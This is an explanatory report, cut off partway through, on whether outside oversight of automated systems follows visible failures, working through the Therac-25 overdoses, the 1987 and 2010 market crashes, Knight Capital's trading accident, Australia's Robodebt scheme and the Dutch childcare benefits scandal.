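# Why oversight of automated systems tends to arrive only after a visible failure

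## What counts as oversight, and what counts as a visible failure?

Oversight of automated systems is the checking that outsiders, such as regulators, courts, auditors and legislatures, do on the machines and programs to which an organisation has handed decisions or actions. In finance, welfare, policing and transport, much of this checking seems to date from shortly after a crash, a scandal or a wrongful arrest. Political scientists call an event that pushes a problem up the agenda in this way a focusing event. These cases don't establish that oversight generally follows failure. With loose enough definitions, the claim fits almost any technology, since almost every technology has a regulator and has gone wrong at some point, and a determined reader can usually find some failure shortly before some rule. Testing the claim requires fixed definitions and dates that could show it to be false.

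An automated system is any machine or program that turns inputs into a decision, a recommendation or a physical action without a person working through each case. Examples include a trading program that places orders, a calculator that sets someone's benefit payment, a face matcher that gives a detective a list of names, the flight software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, and an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use tools over many steps). The face matcher counts even though the detective still decides whether to make an arrest, because a person who trusts the output adds little protection against a wrong one.

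### Who checks, and with what powers

Independent oversight is scrutiny by a body that neither builds nor operates the system and has a right to information about it. A bank's risk desk or an AI company's safety team does not qualify. Its staff may be excellent, and may be the only people who understand the system, but they answer to an organisation that wants to keep it running. Journalists and university researchers are outsiders who can find a fault, but they do not qualify either, because they cannot demand the logs.

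A statute requiring safe machines can be in force for decades without any official inspecting one. Oversight therefore starts only when an outside body inspects the system, or systems of its kind, and can compel changes. Both routine inspection ("police-patrol" oversight) and action only on complaints ("fire-alarm" oversight) count. Oversight is harder to date when a regulator has wide legal powers that it has never used on the system in question. Counting those unused powers as oversight would refute the claim almost by definition, while excluding them would go a long way towards proving it by definition, so the report should give both dates where they differ.

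### Failures, near misses and demonstrations

A visible failure is an error whose harm becomes widely known and which people publicly attribute to the system. If a program underpays ten thousand claimants, the error is hidden if nobody notices it or if everybody blames the claimants. A near miss is a fault or dangerous act that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when flight software issues a wrong command and the pilot catches it in time. A capability demonstration is public evidence that a system could do serious harm, though it has not done so, such as a published video of engineers disabling a test car's brakes by remote control.

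AI policy has not settled these boundaries, and legal duties depend on them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the definition of an "AI incident" affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and who is liable. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for events that lead to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Another collection, AIAAIC, requires that the event "becomes public", according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). If a pilot quietly corrected a wrong AI command, the event would be an incident for the AI Incident Database and a hazard for the OECD, but AIAAIC would not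 include it.

Harmless events get more attention in older safety fields. International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) offers both as models. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that other security-critical sectors also count precursors as incidents, even when nobody was hurt. That is surely right for running a safety programme, but it would be a mistake when asking whether oversight needs a harm to set it off, because defining "failure" to include harmless events would assume an answer to that question.

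The definitions also limit what the databases can show. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles. They probably don't include an error that the news never reported, however much damage it did.

### Four dates and two lags

Four dates describe a case: first use (U), the first documented warning (W), the visible failure (F), and the start of independent oversight (O). These dates give two intervals.

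- Warning lag = O − W
- Response lag = O − F

The warning lag minus the response lag is F − W, the time between the recorded warning and the first public failure that confirmed it. If oversight does come only after failure, cases should show a long warning lag and a short, positive response lag. A negative response lag counts against the claim, because oversight was in force before anything visibly went wrong. So does a system that came under oversight and has never visibly failed, although F then has no date and the response lag has no value. Two long lags would suggest that neither the warning nor the failure did much to prompt oversight. O − U, where U is the date of first use, is how long people lived with the system before anyone outside was checking it.

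All of this looks more exact than it is. Each date takes some judgement, and a short case shows how much.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced its history together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

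The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours, it fired a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe intensity. For deeper ones, it produced X-rays by firing a beam with about a hundred times the current into a target, and a filter evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, so a patient's safety depended on the turntable being in the right position for the beam. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, protective circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against a mismatch whatever the computer did. AECL left many of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software that a single programmer had written over several years, reusing routines from older machines. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

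The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a pre-market notification, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older machines had interlocks that the new one lacked.

Eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines went to clinics in the United States and Canada. On 3 June 1985, a patient being treated on one in Marietta, Georgia, felt a burning heat. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, where a normal dose is around 200. He called the manufacturer, AECL, to ask whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not. He told colleagues about the problem anyway. According to his account in *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), someone from AECL then phoned to warn him that such talk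 was libel unless he had proof.

Seven weeks after Marietta, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the display read "no dose". AECL notified the American and Canadian regulators of a problem. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable and, though it could not reproduce the fault, modified the switch assembly and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". AECL did not mention in its letter to American users that anyone had been hurt. So when a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, the hospital staff had reason to look for causes other than the machine, and at one point they X-rayed her heating pad. They also wrote to AECL. Leveson and Turner quote its reply of 24 February 1986, in which AECL said that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage and that there had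 apparently been no similar cases.

A second accident at the same clinic, with the same operator, broke the pattern. On 21 March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, she typed "x" for X-ray, moved the cursor up, corrected it to "e" for electron, and turned on the beam. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the message, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. On 11 April she made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. Both patients died of their overdoses. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. The magnets took about eight seconds to set, and the program checked for edits only during the first part of that time. A practised typist could finish a correction in the remaining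 seconds, and the program would miss it. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

A sixth overdose, at Yakima on 17 January 1987, came from a different flaw. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain counter was not zero. A setup routine added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The overdose happened because the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment.

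The FDA first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. On 2 May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan. It also rejected AECL's letter to users, which had told them to disable the cursor key without saying why. In the months of correspondence that followed, AECL admitted that no single test plan for the software existed. On 10 February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, the FDA had AECL advise customers to stop routine treatment until further notice, and this advice stood until August. The FDA also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. In an internal memo from February, which Leveson and Turner reproduce, FDA staff conceded that the agency could not find every way in which the software might fail.

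Wider rules came slowly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *House Study Exposes Bad Software*, a congressional committee began looking into software in 1986 because of the overdoses. The newspaper reported four deaths, but Leveson and Turner's account supports at most three, including that of a man who already had terminal cancer. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* describes a draft FDA policy of 1987 on which computer products counted as medical devices. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report device incidents, as manufacturers and importers already had to. The Safe Medical Devices Act, passed that year, let the FDA regulate how companies design their products, and the design controls took effect in 1997.

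It is unclear how much of this the Therac-25 caused. In the preamble to its 1996 rule, the FDA gave a different reason for the Act, citing a study that traced a significant proportion of device recalls to faulty design. By the FDA's figures, adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The Act therefore seems to have been more a response to many failures than to a single notorious one.

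| Date | Preferred reading | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1983, when clinics were treating patients | Late 1982, when the commercial version became available |
| First documented warning | June 1985, Still's call to AECL | 8 November 1985, the Canadian regulator's letter |
| Visible failure | 11 April 1986, the second Tyler overdose | 26 July 1985, the Hamilton overdose |
| Independent oversight in force | 2 May 1986, the FDA declares the machine defective | 1997, design controls take effect |

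The warning is the hardest of these to date. One candidate is Still's call to AECL in June 1985. He asked the right question, and Leveson and Turner think his call should have led to an extensive investigation. But it was a phone call, it came after an injury, and AECL later described it as "some rather odd questions". Someone who wants a written warning from a person with authority would choose the letter of November 1985, in which Canada's radiation bureau asked for changes to the hardware and software. There are also earlier candidates. American medical physicists had set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979, and AECL had found a "cursor up" fault at two clinics in February or March 1985, though nobody can now tell whether it was related. But somebody has nearly always worried about something, so counting earlier concerns like these makes every regulator look slow. A workable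 rule is that a warning must be on record, concern the system in question, and identify the harm or the mechanism that later appeared. Still's call is the warning that this rule selects.

The Marietta accident caused a grave injury, but the error stayed hidden because the manufacturer, AECL, and the operators refused to believe that the machine was responsible. Hamilton is closer to a visible failure, but AECL blamed a switch and did not tell other users that a patient had been hurt. The software fault behind the Tyler accidents had also produced near misses for years without anyone recognising them. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the same bug, which the older machine's protective circuits had kept from harming anyone. If he had discovered and published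 this in 1984, it would have been a fair warning about the Therac-25, though a demonstration on the Therac-25 itself would have been better.

The date chosen for the start of oversight can change whether a case fits the pattern. For the Therac-25, May 1986 is the better date, because neither the Canadian regulator nor the FDA had forced AECL to deal with the software before the Tyler accidents. The argument for an earlier date has some weight. Canada had had a law on radiation-emitting devices since 1971, and the FDA audited AECL's repairs after the Hamilton accident. If that counts as oversight in force, it preceded Tyler, the response lag is negative, and the Therac-25 is a counterexample. The Canadian review was also a good one. It asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate fault, so that an operator could not carry on by pressing a single key. AECL instead cut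 the number of permitted retries from five to three, and the demand was still pending when the Tyler accidents happened. The FDA had classed the defect behind the Hamilton recall as unlikely to do serious lasting harm.

On the preferred readings, the warning lag is eleven months and the response lag is three weeks, about what we would expect if the claim is true. If we start from the Canadian letter, the warning lag is just under six months. If we instead end at 1997, when the FDA's design rules first covered medical software in general, the lags are roughly twelve and eleven years. The short figures measure how quickly an existing agency acted on one machine, and the long ones measure how long it took to regulate the design of machines that had not yet hurt anybody. Patients can still be harmed after oversight begins. The last Yakima patient received his overdose more than eight months after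 the FDA had declared the machine defective, and an AECL manager told the agency that the changes planned after Tyler, which nobody had yet installed, would have prevented it.

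## How did outside checks come to automated trading?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated American stock markets for decades before computers traded on them. This section therefore dates outside checks on automated trading from when officials began to examine the trading programs and the machines that carried their orders, with the power to require repairs.

### The crash of 1987

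On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The largest one-day fall in 1929 was 12.8%. President Reagan appointed a panel to find out why, and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) concluded that portfolio insurance had played a prominent part. Funds using this technique, introduced in the early 1980s, followed computer models and sold as prices fell, often by selling futures on a share index. This can limit a single fund's losses, but when many funds do it together, each fall in prices leads to more selling, which pushes prices down again.

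By the close on the previous Friday, the models called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion, according to *10 Years After*, a 1997 review by SEC officials Lindsey and Pecora. Other traders could predict the remaining sales and sold ahead of them. On the Monday, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion in shares, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in the futures market.

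A second automated system, the New York Stock Exchange's order-routing computer DOT, simply fell behind. Arbitrageurs normally relied on it to keep the price of index futures close to that of the shares, by buying whichever was cheaper and selling the other. By early afternoon DOT was running so late that many of them withdrew. Futures dropped far below shares, potential buyers took this as a sign that shares would fall too, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading.

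People disagreed about how much to blame the programs. The SEC's chairman, Ruder (1988), testified that his staff had found no single factor responsible, although they thought strategies using futures had made the fall faster and worse.

In October 1988 the exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading in all markets once the Dow has fallen by a set amount. A presidential working group had proposed a one-hour halt after a fall of 250 points and a two-hour halt after 400. Circuit breakers give people time to think, but they don't require anyone to inspect the trading systems. Two SEC policy statements, in November 1989 and May 1991, asked exchanges to estimate their computers' capacity, stress-test them and commission an independent assessment every year. SEC staff met the exchanges regularly to discuss the results. Lindsey and Pecora credit the programme with real improvements,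 and by the time they wrote, the New York exchange reported that it could process five times its average volume.

But the exchanges took part voluntarily. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited participants that had not properly acted on the SEC staff's recommendations, and it urged the SEC to make compliance compulsory. The SEC acknowledged the problem in the preamble to *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), which made compliance compulsory. The policy statements addressed the exchanges' computers but not the funds' selling models, which the Task Force had blamed.

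### A rule proposed before the Flash Crash

By 2010 a computer could send more than 1,000 orders a second, and some brokers let customers' computers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no filter in between. Traders called this "naked" access. On 26 January 2010, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) proposed to end it. In its example, a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

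The proposal, known as the Market Access Rule or Rule 15c3-5, required brokers to run automatic checks before an order reached the market. The checks had to block orders that exceeded a preset credit or capital limit or looked like mistakes. The broker had to control the checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive had to certify that they complied with the rule.

The SEC's rule followed several visible failures. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan, meaning to sell one share for 610,000 yen, offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. On 30 September 2008 a flood of erroneous orders from one firm at one point cut Google's share price by 93%. In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a client broker had far exceeded its credit limits despite alerts from the exchange. None of these had shaken the whole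 market. The SEC wrote that it had to be "proactive", and to some extent it was, because it was reasoning from these failures to a larger one that had not yet happened.

A larger failure of a different kind occurred on 6 May 2010, while the proposal was still pending. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed it in a joint report that autumn. The following account comes from their summary, as reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

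Share prices were already falling that afternoon on bad news about European debt. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a popular futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group, which the press widely identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier programme of this size, the group had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using both human traders and algorithms that took account of price.

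Trading volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers wanted to keep them.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much, at first bought from the algorithm and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all the volume, and the algorithm sold faster as volume rose. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about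 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those fifteen seconds. Offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling as the price rose and finished at about 2:51.

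The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp move. When those systems stopped together, orders to sell "at the market" met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. At its lowest, the Dow was down 1,010 points on the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash never triggered, but a safeguard that CME had installed in its own market did work.

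CME disputed the staff's emphasis on the single order, noting in a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) that its 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running. The second figure is a weak defence because 9% was the algorithm's target. The staff's own numbers, which are more informative, show that between 2:32 and 2:45 long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, including some 35,000 sold by the algorithm, while long-term buyers took about 50,000. Without the algorithm's sales, the two sides would have been roughly even if everyone else had behaved the same way, which they might not have. Writing as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In *The Telltale Trade*, the trade-press columnist Daly thought it was just an inopportune trade that could have happened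 to anyone. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, of contributing to the crash by placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to using this tactic, but he had used it on many other days when no crash followed.

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash on 6 May, and adopted it "substantially as proposed" in November. When it adopted the rule, it cited the crash as a striking example of how fast markets could move. The crash may have made the rule easier to pass, but the rule would probably not have stopped the sell order that day, because it covers securities and the order was for E-Mini futures. Even an equivalent rule for futures would have let the order through, because the seller placed it deliberately, to hedge part of a $75 billion portfolio. The CFTC later proposed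 its own rules for algorithmic traders, Regulation AT, but abandoned them.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, had the kind of accident the SEC had imagined in January 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's router, SMARS, took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to various exchanges until it had filled the original. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg without it. In July 2012, Knight's programmers wrote new code for a scheme that the New York exchange was about to launch, and reused the software flag that had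 once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders carrying the flag then reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which received no signal to stop. Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

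In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight since 14 July 2011, with some parts postponed to 30 November. Before the July date, Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls and decided that they met the rule. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop an order. Knight had had an earlier failure in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise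 and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not investigate further. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate, which because of a drafting error attested only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

Knight conducted all of these reviews itself. In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the accident had cost it. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

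The rule took effect a year before Knight's failure, so if oversight began then, Knight is a counterexample to the claim that checks come only after a failure. If oversight began when an outside body first examined the router and could compel changes, the date is probably October 2013, when the settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The later date seems the better one for Knight's router, but it doesn't make the case a simple confirmation of the claim. A regulator had described this type of accident thirty months before it happened and had made a rule to prevent it, but the rule relied on firms to judge their own compliance, and Knight misjudged its own.

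### The rules that followed

Some of the measures usually credited to the Flash Crash took much longer than the first emergency response. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for any large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price while letting others continue, were still an idea in the staff report that autumn. The SEC approved them in 2012, and the exchanges began phasing them in the next year. In July 2012 the SEC also ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders and trades across the market, which ran years late. In January 1988, the Presidential Task Force had asked for a system recording each trade, its time and the ultimate customer.

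Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, turned the voluntary reviews that followed the 1987 crash into legal requirements. The SEC proposed it in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. It took effect on 3 February 2015, and most firms had a further nine months to comply. Exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading venues must have their systems reviewed every year, report serious faults to the SEC and tell it each quarter about material changes. A legal summary on Mondaq traces the proposal partly to Knight and partly to the botched 2012 share flotations of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS. But the regulation covers only about 44 organisations and generally excludes brokers, so it would not have covered the router that failed at Knight.

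| | 1987 crash | Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Early 1980s, for portfolio insurance | Early 2000s, for high-speed algorithms | 2003 or earlier |
| First documented warning | Not established | January 2010, the SEC's proposal; or January 1988, the Task Force on selling without regard to price | January 2010, the SEC's proposal |
| Visible failure | 19 October 1987 | 6 May 2010 | 1 August 2012 |
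| Independent oversight in force | November 1989, voluntary reviews of exchanges; or February 2015, compulsory ones | 14 July 2011, for securities only; or 10 June 2010, if pauses count | 14 July 2011, the rule applies; or October 2013, first enforcement |
| Response lag | 25 months, or 27 years | 14 months, or 5 weeks | Minus 12 months, or plus 14 months |

For the two later cases, the warning lag, counted from the SEC's proposal to the day its rule applied, is about seventeen months. The 27-year figure for the 1987 crash is the strongest evidence in the table against a simple account in which failure brings oversight. The crash led to a voluntary inspection programme within about two years, but officials made it compulsory only after a further run of failures.

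### Europe, and trading with AI

The European Union wrote its rules for trading algorithms after both American accidents, in a law called MiFID II that has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that the definition excludes a program that only chooses which exchange to send an order to. Knight's router would probably have been covered, because it also split orders up. The American rule applies mainly at the point where a broker sends orders to the market, while the European rules also cover how a firm tests and releases an algorithm. Such checks might have caught the missing code on the eighth server. European firms must also be able to cancel all their orders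 at once and must assess their own compliance every year.

Neither system has a separate regime for AI. The Market Access Rule applies to an order whatever kind of program produced it. In Europe, neither MiFID II nor its detailed standard on algorithmic trading mentions AI, according to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes. On 26 February 2026 the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, published guidance that does mention AI. It cited the extended use of AI in trading as its reason (ESMA, 2026), so here supervisors did not wait for an AI trading program to cause a crash.

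Their requests so far have been modest. The guidance is meant to make national supervisors more consistent on testing, governance, outsourcing and the checks that firms run before sending an order, where their practices had diverged. It does not bind firms, and a firm that departs from it need not explain why. Macfarlanes reports that supervisors expect each firm to consider how AI affects its algorithms as part of its annual self-assessment. Knight's compliance department had found nothing wrong in a similar exercise.

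## Why did welfare systems make wrong decisions for years before independent review?

Knight Capital quickly discovered that its router had failed, because the firm was losing its own money. When a welfare agency's program generates false debts, the agency takes in money, and each person who loses money gets a letter about what looks like an individual mistake. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan sent thousands of these letters. People in all three places could appeal to a tribunal or court from the start, but it took years for an outside body with the power to force changes to examine how the agencies made their decisions.

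### Robodebt

Under Australian law, a person's unemployment benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual totals. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, spread each person's annual earnings evenly over the year. Its program compared this average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit. Where the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation, and if the person could not give one or never answered, it demanded money back. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

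Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each and to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although the person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but most people who claim unemployment benefit have earnings that change during the year.

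Officials had raised the legal problem before the program existed. The best account of what they knew is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. In October 2014 Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. One official there thought it laughable and another thought it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither told Human Services. On 7 November David Mason, a policy official at Social Services, wrote to colleagues that averaging did not comply with the law and could produce wrong debts. "We can't see how such decisions could be defended in a tribunal or court", he wrote. A colleague emailed that the department would take the idea "off the table". On 18 December a departmental lawyer agreed, in one sentence, that debts calculated this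 way might not be consistent with the legislation. The Christmas shutdown then began, and nobody passed this advice on to Human Services.

Human Services tested averaging on 866,857 past records and found that it made debts 13.06% larger. A January 2015 draft brief put the expected savings and debts at A$1.2 billion.

Social Services raised its objection in January and February 2015. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a brief that mentioned a possible need to change the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor any legal difficulty, and the committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing that proposal. The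 commission cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

The failure became visible at the end of 2016. By then the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ, and newspapers were reporting on families who got them at Christmas and on a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, responded in January 2017 by opening an inquiry on his own initiative.

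The Ombudsman's inquiry should have ended the scheme. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) covers testimony by Mark Gladman, a Human Services lawyer, that he told a colleague on 10 January that the argument for averaging was "weak". Social Services gave the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice along with newer advice that reached the opposite conclusion, and falsely said that the scheme had changed in between. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. A month before, on 8 March, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had ruled in one claimant's case that averaging was unlawful. The tribunal did not publish such first-level decisions, and neither department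 took the matter further. LSJ reports that ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's inquiry in the scheme's defence. It is quite possible that the inquiry prolonged Robodebt.

Litigation finally worked. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took the case of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. The lawyers then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and conceded Amato's case. Five years after Mason's email, the court declared Amato's debt invalid in orders that both sides had agreed to.

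The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 it settled a class action by refunding more than A$720 million and paying another A$112 million in compensation. Press reports value that settlement at between A$1.2 billion and A$1.8 billion, probably depending on how they count debts that the government cancelled but had never collected. After an appeal, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$548 million, according to ACOSS (2025), a welfare advocacy body; iTnews reports that A$475 million of that sum is compensation. The scheme was meant to save over a billion dollars but had a net cost of A$565 million, according to a Royal Commission figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

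The Robodebt Royal Commission, which a new government set up in 2022, made 57 recommendations in its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted this loosely, saying that oversight "may include" such a body, as Information Age reported.

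The body does not exist. In July 2026 ministers announced in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* that they would "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies, roughly what they had accepted three years earlier. On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to legislate the recommendations, and OPAX, a parliamentary tracker, lists no vote on it (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Among other reforms, a new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and its members must report systemic problems and publish significant decisions, according to the Australian Government. These duties would have been useful in March 2017, but they still depend on somebody bringing a case.

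For most of a year, an automated tool set the level of home-care funding for older Australians, and staff could not override results they thought were wrong. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney says the government allowed overrides only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and then only for results that were "clearly incorrect". She was promoting her own bill, but the Council on the Ageing, which represents older people, also complained about the lack of a human check.

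### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the program was only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part. Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim an allowance that covers much of the bill. From 2013, the tax authority, which pays the allowance, used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the model had picked them. The model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted its scoring from past examples. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that one of its inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. A foreign parent could therefore get a higher score than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise identical.

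A check could do great harm to somebody who had made a small mistake because of how the tax authority recovered money. For example, a family with a childcare bill of €10,000 and an allowance of €9,000 would have to pay the remaining €1,000 itself. If it could prove only €800 of that payment, a proportionate rule would recognise costs of €9,800, grant 90% of that amount, and require the family to return €180. The tax authority's practice was instead to deny the whole allowance for that year because the family had not proved its full contribution, so it had to return €9,000. Officials could also label parents as deliberate or grossly negligent, which usually barred them from a normal repayment plan.

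Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, got a bill for more than €100,000. The ordeal took nine years of her life, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The bill came in 2012, a year before the tax authority began to use the model, so the recovery practice must have been enough to ruin her without it, though her story is often used as an example of what the algorithm did. Many other early victims came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childminding agency and treated all its clients as likely frauds. The model made the selection faster, and made it worse for foreigners.

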